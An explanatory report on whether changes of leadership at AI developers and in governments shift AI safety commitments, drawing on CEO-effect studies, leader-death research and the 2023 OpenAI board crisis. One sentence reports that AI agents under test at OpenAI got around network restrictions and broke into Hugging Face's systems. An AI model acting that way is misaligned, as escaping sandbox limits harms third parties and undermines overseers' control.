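# How changes of leadership at AI developers and in governments affect AI safety commitments

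## What is a safety posture, and who can change it?

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence and the governments that oversee them have made many promises about safety. These include testing new models for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, holding back models that prove too dangerous, and telling the public what the tests find. Some of these promises have become stricter, while others have weakened or disappeared. Many of the people behind them have also changed. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within a week. Britain got a new government in 2024, and the United States a new president in 2025.

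A change of leader may sometimes explain a change in safety promises, but promises can also change under the same chief executive. Dario Amodei has led Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, since its founding in 2021, and its safety policy has changed a good deal in that time. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version to September 2023 and an update to 26 May 2026. So it takes some care to work out how much depends on who holds the post. A leadership succession is the replacement of a person or group with authority over AI decisions, such as a chief executive, a board, a president or the head of an agency. The companies that matter most are the frontier developers, which build models at or near the most capable level of the day.

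### Promises, resources and conduct

An organisation's safety posture is the promises it makes, the resources it commits and the actions it takes to limit serious harm from its AI, or from AI it governs. The promises are its published policies, pledges and laws. The resources are staff, money and computing power (often called "compute", or time on specialised chips). The actions include running tests, delaying releases and enforcing rules. Any of the three can change without the others.

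An early example is OpenAI's Superalignment team, set up in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, based on half a dozen people who knew the team's work, that the team never got close to 20% and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. Five sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023. The promise stood until OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. A breach would have been hard to prove because, according to one source, nobody had told the team whether 20% meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or next to nothing until the fourth year.

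A company can also increase its safety resources while it is rewriting its promises. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its main safety policy, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the overhead of its new monitoring at about 20% of compute. Outsiders often cannot determine what a company spends. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July 2026, but OpenAI replied that the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The public record is much better on promises than on resources because anyone can compare two versions of a policy, while budgets mostly become public through leaks.

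### The instruments

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Its core consists of what the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls if-then commitments, under which the company will take a certain precaution if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company that writes a framework can also revise it. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level, in cybersecurity,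 two weeks after the news that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI had, however, written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no court or regulator can enforce as such. OpenAI (2023) dates its own commitments to July of that year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, so most frameworks also began as voluntary commitments. Companies largely report on their own progress, as OpenAI (2025) did before a summit in Paris. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had fulfilled earlier pledges unevenly, and note that the frameworks have no standard outside audit. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, nevertheless regards such pledges as the governance that actually operates for the most capable systems.

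An executive order is a US president's written instruction to federal agencies. A president can issue one quickly because it needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke it without a vote. An order can direct agencies to use powers they already have, such as the power to demand information from companies, but it cannot give them powers that neither Congress nor the Constitution has granted.

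A statute is a law passed by a legislature. It binds everyone it covers, whoever leads them, and only another vote can amend or repeal it. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in 2024, and California's SB 53 sets rules on how developers publish their safety frameworks and report incidents. To comply with these laws, OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which covers smaller harms than its Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The risks covered by the *Frontier Governance Framework* include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

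### Who can decide what

Eight posts matter most. Their powers differ between companies and between countries, but the usual pattern is this:

| Post | Can decide alone | Needs others to |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Whether to release a model; how much to spend on safety; who leads the safety work | Keep the post, or override the board |
| Board of directors | Who is chief executive; whether to reverse a management decision | Supply the facts and carry out its decisions |
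| Controlling shareholder | Who sits on the board | Run the company, unless the shareholder is also an executive |
| Head of safety | Which tests to run within the budget; what to recommend; whether to resign | Stop a release or enlarge the budget |
| Head of government | Who serves as minister or adviser; in the US, which executive orders to sign or revoke | Pass or repeal a statute |
| Minister | A department's priorities and its instructions to agencies | Legislate, or spend beyond the department's budget |
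| Adviser | What to draft and what to put before the leader | Give any of it legal force |
| Agency head | What to test, whom to hire and what to publish, within the mandate | Change the mandate or the budget |

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision on release and accepts whatever risk remains. The same person funds the safety work. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the chief executive or designate appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without it. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision afterwards. In May 2026 OpenAI still referred readers to these rules.

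Anthropic has limited its chief executive's discretion slightly further in one situation. Developers sometimes justify going ahead by marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what other companies' models already pose. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a decision that rests partly on that argument needs the approval of both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. That makes each of them a veto player, a person or body whose agreement is needed before a policy can change. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, though a commitment to keep the post does not determine who holds it.

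One person can also hold two roles. Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive of Meta and controls a majority of its shareholder votes, so Meta's board cannot realistically remove him. OpenAI's directors could, at least formally, dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman.

Governments spread authority more widely. An American president can change the leadership and priorities of CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, without a new law. (The centre began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026.) The president of the European Commission cannot change the AI Act alone, because the Commission can only propose amendments, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments must adopt. In China, the Communist Party's leadership has authority over the ministries, so a minister's title does not reliably show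 who decides.

### What presses on whoever holds the post

Structural forces are pressures that act on whoever holds a post. Competition is the one that AI executives mention most. A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not, and Bengio and colleagues describe the same trade-off in competition between countries. OpenAI's policy allows it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, provided that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, that OpenAI announces the change, and that it stays more protective than the rival.

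Capital affects a safety posture more slowly, but its influence is hard to escape. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of those commitments run for years, so whoever runs Anthropic next will inherit the bills and need the revenue to pay them.

Law constrains leaders by penalizing some choices, and it can protect a cautious executive if it applies equally to rivals. Public opinion influences heads of government through elections, and chief executives less directly, through customers, recruits and the politicians who might regulate the company.

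Accidents and new capabilities can change a leader's mind, or at least their agenda, within weeks. Between May and July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The first signs that Astra might reach the Critical level came soon afterwards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) cited both developments as evidence of growing risk when it set out stronger safeguards. But new capabilities can also give leaders a reason to press ahead, since a model that can break into well-defended systems is valuable to customers and armed forces. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on superintelligence and also wrote that countries have a growing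 stake in building the most capable systems.

### Three readings

The leader effect is the part of an outcome that would have differed if someone else had held the post. Nobody can observe it directly, because only one person held the post at the time. People who watched the same events disagree about its size.

One reading is that leaders determine a developer's safety posture. At OpenAI a single person can approve a release, fund the safety work and choose the advisers, so that person's priorities should affect the company's posture. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he left because he had lost trust in its leadership to handle human-level AI responsibly. The history of the Superalignment team also fits this reading. Its co-leader Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. Kahn's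 sources said the team had then lost the only member with enough standing to win it compute, though one source disagreed and said the shortage had existed from the start. The main question is whether a different chief executive, with the same rivals and the same scarce chips, would have given the team more. If leaders do determine posture, it should shift soon after a new leader takes over, in the direction that leader already favoured, and should not shift at similar organisations that kept their leaders.

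A second reading is that circumstances drive posture and leaders follow. Rosenbacke and colleagues write, "This is not a story about the people." Their best evidence comes from September 2026, when Amodei wrote that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves frontier capabilities. Altman agreed, Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction. These men are rivals, and some are in open conflict, yet none thought he could slow the field alone. If circumstances are the whole explanation, organisations should change course at about the same time whether or not they changed leaders, and successors should adopt postures similar to their predecessors'. This reading calls for caution because a chief executive who blames the race also excuses himself. However, in an interview with Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact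 with other AI companies*, Altman said the industry needed to put aside egos as well as competition.

The third reading is that institutions determine how much a leader can change. The political scientist George Tsebelis, who developed the theory of veto players, argued that policy becomes harder to change as more veto players must agree, especially when they want different things. On this view, a new leader could transform policy where one signature is enough but barely change it where a legislature has to vote. Rosenbacke and colleagues lean this way too when they ask who inside or outside a company can stop a release. But formal rules may not describe real power, and Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a committee can exist and have no influence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 75% for its rules on when to proceed or stop, and 0% for naming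 who is responsible for each risk. Leaders also write many of the rules that are supposed to constrain them, and pick the people who apply those rules. If a board or trust has never refused its chief executive anything, its record doesn't show whether it would do so when needed.

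## How can a leader's influence be told apart from circumstances?

Comparing an organisation before and after its leader changed may not show which of these readings is right, because organisations seldom change leaders at random. Whatever prompted the succession may also have caused what came after it, which is known as the selection problem. A board that dismisses its chief executive after a terrible year will usually see a better one next, because terrible years tend to involve some bad luck, and the new chief executive gets the credit. A board may also settle on a new strategy first and then hire someone known for pursuing it. The same problem arises with countries, because economic conditions affect who leads them. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* summarises research which found that coups are rarer when growth is good, and that recessions make US presidents less likely to win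 re-election. If growth changes at about the same time as the leader, the leader may therefore not be the cause.

People also confuse the effect of replacing a leader with the effect of a sitting leader's choices. If a board always picked successors who thought exactly like their predecessors, replacing the chief executive would change nothing, even if each one personally made every important decision. A quiet handover is therefore weak evidence that leaders are powerless. Conversely, a succession may disrupt a company for months and drive out good staff before the new chief executive has decided anything. Anthropic has never changed its chief executive, but its approach to safety may still owe a great deal to Amodei.

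### Splitting up the variation in profits

The oldest statistical approach measures how much of the variation in companies' results is associated with who was in charge, rather than examining individual successions. The sociologists Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor began this work in 1972 with a study of 167 large American companies from 1946 to 1965. Hambrick and Quigley (2014) explain in *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance* that the two first calculated how much variation the calendar year, the industry and the company could explain, and only then added the chief executive. The chief executive accounted for 14.5% of the variation in return on sales. Later American studies mostly found between 10% and 20%, with a full range of 8.7% to 31.6%.

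A small example shows what such a percentage means. Companies A and B each have one chief executive in years 1 and 2 and another in years 3 and 4. To keep it simple, ignore industries and calendar years. Their profits, as a percentage of assets, are:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 9 | 11 | 5 | 7 |
| Company B | 3 | 1 | 7 | 5 |

The average of all eight numbers is 6. Squaring each number's distance from 6 and adding up the squares gives a total variation of 72. Company A averages 8 and company B averages 4, each 2 away from 6, so differences between the companies account for 8 × 2² = 32. The chief executives average 10 and 6 at company A, and 2 and 6 at company B. Each is 2 away from their company's average, so differences between chief executives at the same company account for another 8 × 2² = 32. The remaining 8 arises because each year's result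 is 1 away from its chief executive's average. The companies and the chief executives therefore each explain 44% of the variation, leaving 11% unexplained by the model.

The calculation does not show why company A did worse after year 2. If a valuable patent expired that winter, the whole drop would still count as an effect of the chief executive. Even if all eight numbers were random, the four chief executives' averages would differ somewhat. In a table of this shape, that would produce a "chief executive effect" of 2/7, or 29%, on average.

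In 2014 Markus Fitza, a management researcher then at Texas A&M University, raised this objection using data from the 1,500 largest American firms from 1993 to 2012, according to the trade magazine Carrier Management (2015). With the real profits, he found a chief executive effect of 17.7%. He then kept the same firms, years and chief executives but replaced every profit figure with a random number. Over 100 repetitions, the effect still averaged 13.3%. After allowing for a margin of error, he concluded that the part clearly distinguishable from chance could be as small as 3.9%.

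Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger than Chance*, replied that the random result was an artefact of including so many chief executives in the model. Their sample had 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 firms, which leaves 2,228 ways for a chief executive's average to depart from the firm's. Dividing 2,228 by the sample's 20,348 yearly results gives 11%, which is what they got when they fed random numbers into the same method. A standard correction, adjusted R-squared, removes the part that extra categories would explain by chance. They preferred multilevel modelling, which treats chief executives as groups within firms and firms as groups within industries.

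| Method | Effect with real profits | Effect with random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Fitza's original method | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| The same method, repeated by Quigley and Graffin | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| With the correction for the number of categories | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Multilevel modelling | 21.8% | 0.1% |

This answers the technical half of Fitza's objection but doesn't deal with luck that lasts for a chief executive's whole tenure. Quigley and Graffin concede this and give the example of Mary Barra, who inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches when she took over General Motors. They expect good and bad luck to cancel out over many chief executives. Luck does cancel out in an average, but the method measures variance, which luck increases. For example, if two chief executives have true effects on profit of +2 and −2 points, the average squared effect is 4. If each also has an equal chance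 of 2 points of good or bad luck, the possible results are +4, 0, 0 and −4, and the average square is 8, so the measured effect doubles even though the true effects haven't changed.

Fitza's first simulation drew a fresh random number for every year, so it didn't include this kind of lasting luck. *How much do CEOs really matter?* (Fitza, 2017) used more realistic assumptions about chance and found that the effect of leadership was almost indistinguishable from chance, whichever method it used. It seems safest to treat figures such as 21.8% as the share of profit that varies with chief executives' terms in office, only part of which is their doing.

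Estimates of a leader's influence also depend on the baseline. The usual method compares a chief executive with the company's average over the whole period, including that chief executive's own years. Hambrick and Quigley point out that by this measure Louis Gerstner, whom many people credit with saving IBM, was a poor chief executive. They prefer to compare each chief executive with the company's condition on arrival and with similar companies' performance during the same years, which gives a much larger estimate of chief executives' overall effect. A new chief executive at an AI company should be judged the same way, since safety commitments may already have been weakening when the old one left.

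### Managers who move, fall ill or die

Profit is a rather indirect measure of a leader's influence, because it also depends on customers, competitors and the economy, whereas a chief executive can more or less decide a company's safety policy. *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) is useful here because it examined decisions as well as profits and followed managers from one company to another. It tracked slightly over 500 senior managers who had each spent at least three years at two or more of about 600 large American firms between 1969 and 1999. If a company borrows more while a certain manager is there, and that manager's next company does too, the manager may be the reason.

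Such habits appeared in most kinds of decision, but to very different degrees. Adding managers' identities to the model raised the share of variation it explained by about 11 percentage points for acquisitions, 7 for dividends, 5 for research spending, and only about 2 for debt levels. When a manager's first firm carried one percentage point more debt than expected, the manager's second firm tended to carry about half a point more than expected.

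Bertrand and Schoar write that they do not hope to estimate a causal effect, since no one assigns executives to companies at random. But they did check the timing by pretending that each manager had joined the second firm three years before the real date and looking for signs of the manager's habits in those years. They found almost none, so the changes mostly came after the manager arrived. This is evidence against the idea that boards were already changing course, but it doesn't rule it out, because a board may wait for the new manager before acting on an existing plan.

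The method also can't separate a manager's influence from the company's if the manager worked at only one company throughout the data. Several leaders of frontier developers also founded them, so researchers can't observe the company without the founder or the founder at a comparable company.

*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) separates a chief executive's influence from a company's circumstances by looking at what happens when the chief executive is in hospital. The company and its chief executive stay the same, and only the chief executive's presence varies. The paper combines hospital records with data on 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012. Profitability and investment both fell when the chief executive was in hospital. The effect was larger at growing firms, at family-controlled firms, and in industries that depend heavily on skilled staff, all of which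 somewhat resemble AI companies. The hospitalisation of other senior executives had no similar effect.

This is good evidence about what sitting leaders contribute, with almost no selection problem. But it concerns small and medium-sized businesses, and a hospital stay does not put anyone with different views in charge. Nor does it show that other executives are unimportant. *The relative importance of CEOs and non-CEOs over firm performance* (Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle, 2019) compared 2,687 American chief executives with 11,501 other top managers and found that the others also had important, though smaller, effects. The study divides up the variance in firm performance, so Fitza's warning about luck applies to it.

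Deaths of chief executives show more directly what happens when a leader is replaced. In a 2010 working paper, Bennedsen and colleagues found that Danish firms' results declined when a chief executive died, but not when a board member did. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2024), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, studied how the stock market reacted to chief executives' deaths and concluded that many chief executives reduce the value of their companies. The deaths of old chief executives tended to add value. If some successions improve results and others worsen them, the average change can be close to zero even though leaders matter a lot.

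### Deaths of national leaders

The best-known study of countries, *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005), takes this into account. It covers 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. It excludes the 28 assassinations, since a crisis may provoke an assassination, and keeps the natural deaths and accidents, whose timing is more or less unrelated to the economy. For the 57 of these deaths with usable growth figures, it compares average growth in the five years before the death with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

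Growth did not rise or fall on average after these deaths. It changed by more than usual, in both directions. Jones and Olken measured this with a ratio, *J*, which equals 1 if growth changes no more around a leader's death than it would in any other ten years. Their estimate was 1.312, so the variance of the changes was 31% larger than normal. To turn this into an effect on growth, they used

θ² = (*J* − 1) × σ² / (*T* × (1 − ρ)).

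Here θ is the difference that one standard deviation of leader quality makes to annual growth, σ is the normal year-to-year variation in growth (6 percentage points), *T* is the number of years on each side (5), and ρ is the correlation between one leader's quality and the next one's. If the two are uncorrelated, ρ is 0 and θ is about 1.5 percentage points a year. That is a large effect, since an economy growing 1.5 points faster will be about 16% larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been.

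The formula also makes the distinction between replacement and choice precise. If successors closely resemble their predecessors, ρ is near 1, and *J* will be near 1 even if θ is large. A very powerful leader can therefore have no visible effect in this kind of data if the next leader is similar.

The result depended heavily on the type of government. For 29 autocrats, *J* was 1.621 and the implied effect was 2.1 percentage points of growth a year. For 22 leaders of democracies, *J* was 1.000, so their deaths made no detectable difference. Among the autocrats, the nine who ruled without political parties had a strong effect, while the 15 who ruled alongside parties had no detectable effect. This fits the theory of veto players well. But the groups are small, and autocracies also differ from democracies in how they choose leaders and how easily they remove bad ones. With only 22 deaths of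 democratic leaders, the study could also have missed a modest effect in democracies.

Jones and Olken then looked at particular policies. Inflation changed after the deaths of autocrats, which suggests that monetary policy had depended on them, but they found no persuasive evidence of changes in government spending, trade or armed conflict. They had tariff data for only 16 of the deaths. In later work on assassination attempts between 1875 and 2004, they found that successful assassinations of autocrats led on average to a sustained move towards democracy (described in Kellogg School of Management, 2008). A leader's influence therefore depends on the outcome as well as the country. A democratic president who can't do much about economic growth may still have wide discretion over an agency or an executive order.

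### Which leaders matter, and which decisions last

Gautam Mukunda, a political scientist who was teaching at Harvard Business School when he published *Indispensable* in 2012, has a theory about which leaders are likely to make a difference. He told Fox, in *Being the Best Leader for the Situation*, that organisations always have some process for evaluating potential leaders, which he calls filtration. Someone who spends decades rising through an institution has passed many evaluations. The other finalists have too, so they will all be rather similar and it hardly matters which of them gets the job. The Harvard Gazette (2012) adds that a strict process may produce competent leaders but will rarely produce a transformative one. An outsider, an heir or a founder has gone through less filtering and may be very different from whoever would otherwise have had the post.

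The theory predicts that unfiltered leaders will matter more, for better or worse. Fortune's *Does experience really count for leaders* (2012) quotes Mukunda as writing that they "will tend to be great successes or great failures." His examples include Abraham Lincoln, who was unfiltered, and Winston Churchill, whom he contrasts with his filtered predecessor, Neville Chamberlain. Among AI companies, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk run companies they founded, whereas Satya Nadella had worked at Microsoft for 22 years before he became its chief executive. On Mukunda's account, Microsoft's choice of leader should therefore have made less difference.

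The evidence for the theory is much weaker than the evidence from deaths. Mukunda relies on historical cases, and a historian who already knows that a leader was extraordinary may easily see that leader's career as unusual. Fortune's reviewer doubted some of the history, including Mukunda's judgement that Thomas Jefferson, whom he counts as filtered, played only a minimal part in the Louisiana Purchase. Even an unusual leader may not be free to act. An unfiltered president can revoke an executive order without Congress but still needs Congress to repeal a statute.

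Presidents' own preferences may not be enough to explain whether they revoke an opponent's executive orders. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, examined how long orders going back to 1937 lasted and why. She used survival analysis, which estimates the chance that an order still in force at a given time will end in the next period. Her explanation combines fixed features of the order with the political climate, which changes after the order is signed, so a change of president is only one of the risks an order faces.

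*Executive action that lasts*, which extends Thrower's data to 2021, finds that presidents have revoked only about a quarter of executive orders. Some orders have results that a successor cannot undo, such as the release of secret information, so revoking them achieves little. Others remain in force because nobody cares about them. In 1986 Ronald Reagan used a single order to revoke more than 360 others, most of which had long since served their purpose. These made up about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's original data, and her main results are weaker without that order. A count of revocations is therefore a poor measure of how much a new president has changed policy, because it includes obsolete orders and omits those that officials have quietly stopped enforcing.

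### Tests for a handful of cases

No head of a frontier developer has died in office, and leadership has changed far too few times for statistical analysis. The cases since 2023 still allow four cruder tests.

The first thing to check is timing. If a policy was drafted before the new leader took over, or safety commitments were already weakening, that counts against the leader having caused the change. A change made years later may well be the leader's choice, but it is hard to attribute to the succession. The reason for the succession also matters. Voters in Britain's 2024 election were mostly thinking about things other than AI, so that change of leader is less likely to share a cause with later changes in AI policy than one at a company whose board removes its chief executive in a dispute about how the company is run. But an election also brings in a party and its advisers, and timing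 cannot separate their influence from the leader's.

A second check is to compare the organisation with similar ones whose leaders stayed. Suppose a developer with a new chief executive drops three of its ten safety commitments within a year, while two competitors that kept theirs drop one and three, an average of two. The new chief executive then accounts for roughly one of the three dropped commitments, and with so few companies even that could be chance. A more serious weakness is that the companies watch each other. If the new chief executive's decision led the competitors to drop commitments, subtracting their average would hide much of that leader's influence.

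Reversals can be more informative because they test the same organisation twice. If a policy changes when a leader leaves and changes back when the leader returns, while competition and the law stay the same, the leader is the most likely cause. Altman returned to OpenAI within days, which left little time for outside circumstances to change, but also little time for policy to change. When leaders reverse their own policies, a change of leader cannot be the explanation. Something else must have changed, even if only the leader's mind, and an accident or a new capability shortly beforehand is a good candidate.

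The last test is to find out who made the decision. Minutes, internal messages, drafts and sworn testimony can show who proposed a change, who objected, and whether the leader overruled them. Records made before the outcome was known deserve more weight. Leaders' public explanations deserve less, because leaders have reasons to take credit for popular decisions and blame circumstances for unpopular ones. Leaks are also biased, because people who lost an argument are more likely to talk to journalists.

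A clear record of who made a decision doesn't show whether someone else would have decided differently. A chief executive may overrule the safety team when any plausible chief executive would have done the same. The most useful evidence is what the other people who could realistically have had the job said or did about the same issue before anyone knew who would get it.

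## What did the removal and return of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023 change?

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, and he returned as chief executive five days later. Three of the four directors who had voted against him then left the board. The lasting change of leadership was therefore on the board, although most accounts of the crisis concentrate on Altman.

The episode is unusually well documented. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued the company in 2024, and the trial in spring 2026 made private messages and sworn testimony public. On 18 May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had brought his claims too late, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the directors were right about Altman. GeekWire, a technology news site that went through more than 200 of the documents, points out that Musk's side selected the exhibits to support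 its case, so they need to be read with some care.

### The five days

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still governed the whole organization, including the commercial company that sold ChatGPT. The independent directors held no shares in the business. Under bylaws from 2016, a majority of the board could remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting.

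The board had nine members at the start of 2023, but three left during the year. The remaining six were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. Sutskever and the independent directors now had four of the six votes, a majority they would not have had on the nine-member board.

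On the evening of Thursday 16 November, the four told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would become interim chief executive. At noon on Friday they told Altman he was being removed. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company; he resigned within hours. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported three more departures that day, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, and Aleksander Madry, who led a team evaluating risks from AI. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, heard the news 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did.

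By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. The board instead replaced Murati with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. That night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), OpenAI's directors also met with Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, declined.

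On Monday about 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board did. On Tuesday Altman exchanged messages with Microsoft's executives about possible directors, and by evening he had proposed a board of three: D'Angelo, the software executive Bret Taylor, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman would return as chief executive without a seat on the board, and would accept an investigation into his conduct. OpenAI announced the deal late that night. Formally, the old board rehired Altman and appointed its own successors.

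### Why the decision did not hold

The board had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, but it couldn't make anyone work for his successor. The employees knew how to build the models, and Microsoft supplied the computing power and much of the money. Microsoft had no seat on the board, and under its 2019 agreement it could block a merger or a change in OpenAI's structure, but not the dismissal of the chief executive. Its influence that week came from being able to hire everyone who left.

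Carrying out a threat to resign is much harder than signing one, because each employee risks being one of the few who leave. Microsoft's offer removed most of that risk, because the whole staff could move together and keep the same boss and the same computers. Nadella later confirmed under oath that Microsoft had estimated the cost of absorbing the team at roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested shares. That averages about $32 million for each of the 770 employees, although individual amounts would have varied enormously.

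Toner testified that Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat more credible and "changed the calculus for us" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). The directors had a duty to the nonprofit's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, benefits everyone. If almost all the staff left for Microsoft, the directors would control a nonprofit that could no longer do much about AGI. Nadella denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman and said he had wanted to stop the team from going to Google or to Musk's company, xAI (Atkins, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*). Both accounts can be true, since an offer meant to keep staff away from Google would still have strengthened Altman's position.

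The employees also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. The letter is therefore hard to read as a vote of confidence in Altman, since some people may have signed out of loyalty and others because they were worried about their shares or because their colleagues were signing. Sutskever testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed, as Ortutay and O'Brien report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026).

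The directors also made mistakes. They gave Murati less than a day to prepare, and within two days she was trying to bring Altman back. Sutskever had written a 52-page document about Altman's conduct for the board, but the directors did not publish it or explain their reasons in any detail. Staff and investors therefore had to weigh a vague accusation against what they knew of Altman. Nadella, who called the board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city", testified that he never got a specific explanation.

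A fuller explanation from the board might have persuaded some employees to wait, and a successor who wanted the job and had the staff's respect would have helped a good deal. But better preparation would not have changed the share sale or Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI, so the board might still have failed. Altman later called the episode a governance failure, according to California Insider, because the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work". OpenAI's employees and its largest investor were in effect veto players, able to block his dismissal although no document gave them that right.

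### Why the board acted

The board publicly gave only one reason for removing Altman, a lack of candour. During the crisis, many people suspected that a technical advance had frightened the directors, but Toner rejected this explanation in her May 2024 account. According to Fortune (2024), she said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

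The timing supports her, because Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before the vote, so his doubts went back to about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The document he wrote at the directors' request accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. In April 2026 *The New Yorker* published an investigation that drew on memos by Sutskever and by Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the magazine's description of "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Both men now run companies that compete with OpenAI, which is a reason for caution about what they say today, but they wrote the memos while they worked there, so hindsight about the crisis cannot have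 shaped them.

Some of the alleged dishonesty was about safety. According to Futurism, Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. McCauley testified more generally that the nonprofit structure relied on management to keep the board informed, that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them, and that they expected the stakes to get much higher (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

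The two sides described the launch of ChatGPT differently. Toner and McCauley testified that they had no advance notice and found out from social media. Altman called the launch a "research preview" of existing technology and said the board had been discussing a chat product for months, though he acknowledged that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about this release. He also denied the broader charge, telling the court that there had been "misunderstandings" but that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

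There is much less evidence that the board acted because it wanted slower or more cautious development. Shear denied at the time that a disagreement had caused the dismissal. While looking for a replacement, the directors reportedly offered the job to Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, who both declined. Neither was known for wanting to slow down development. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board, and in March 2024 OpenAI announced its conclusion that Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal". His behaviour could still have justified removal without making it compulsory. OpenAI's summary attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety. OpenAI released no written report, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

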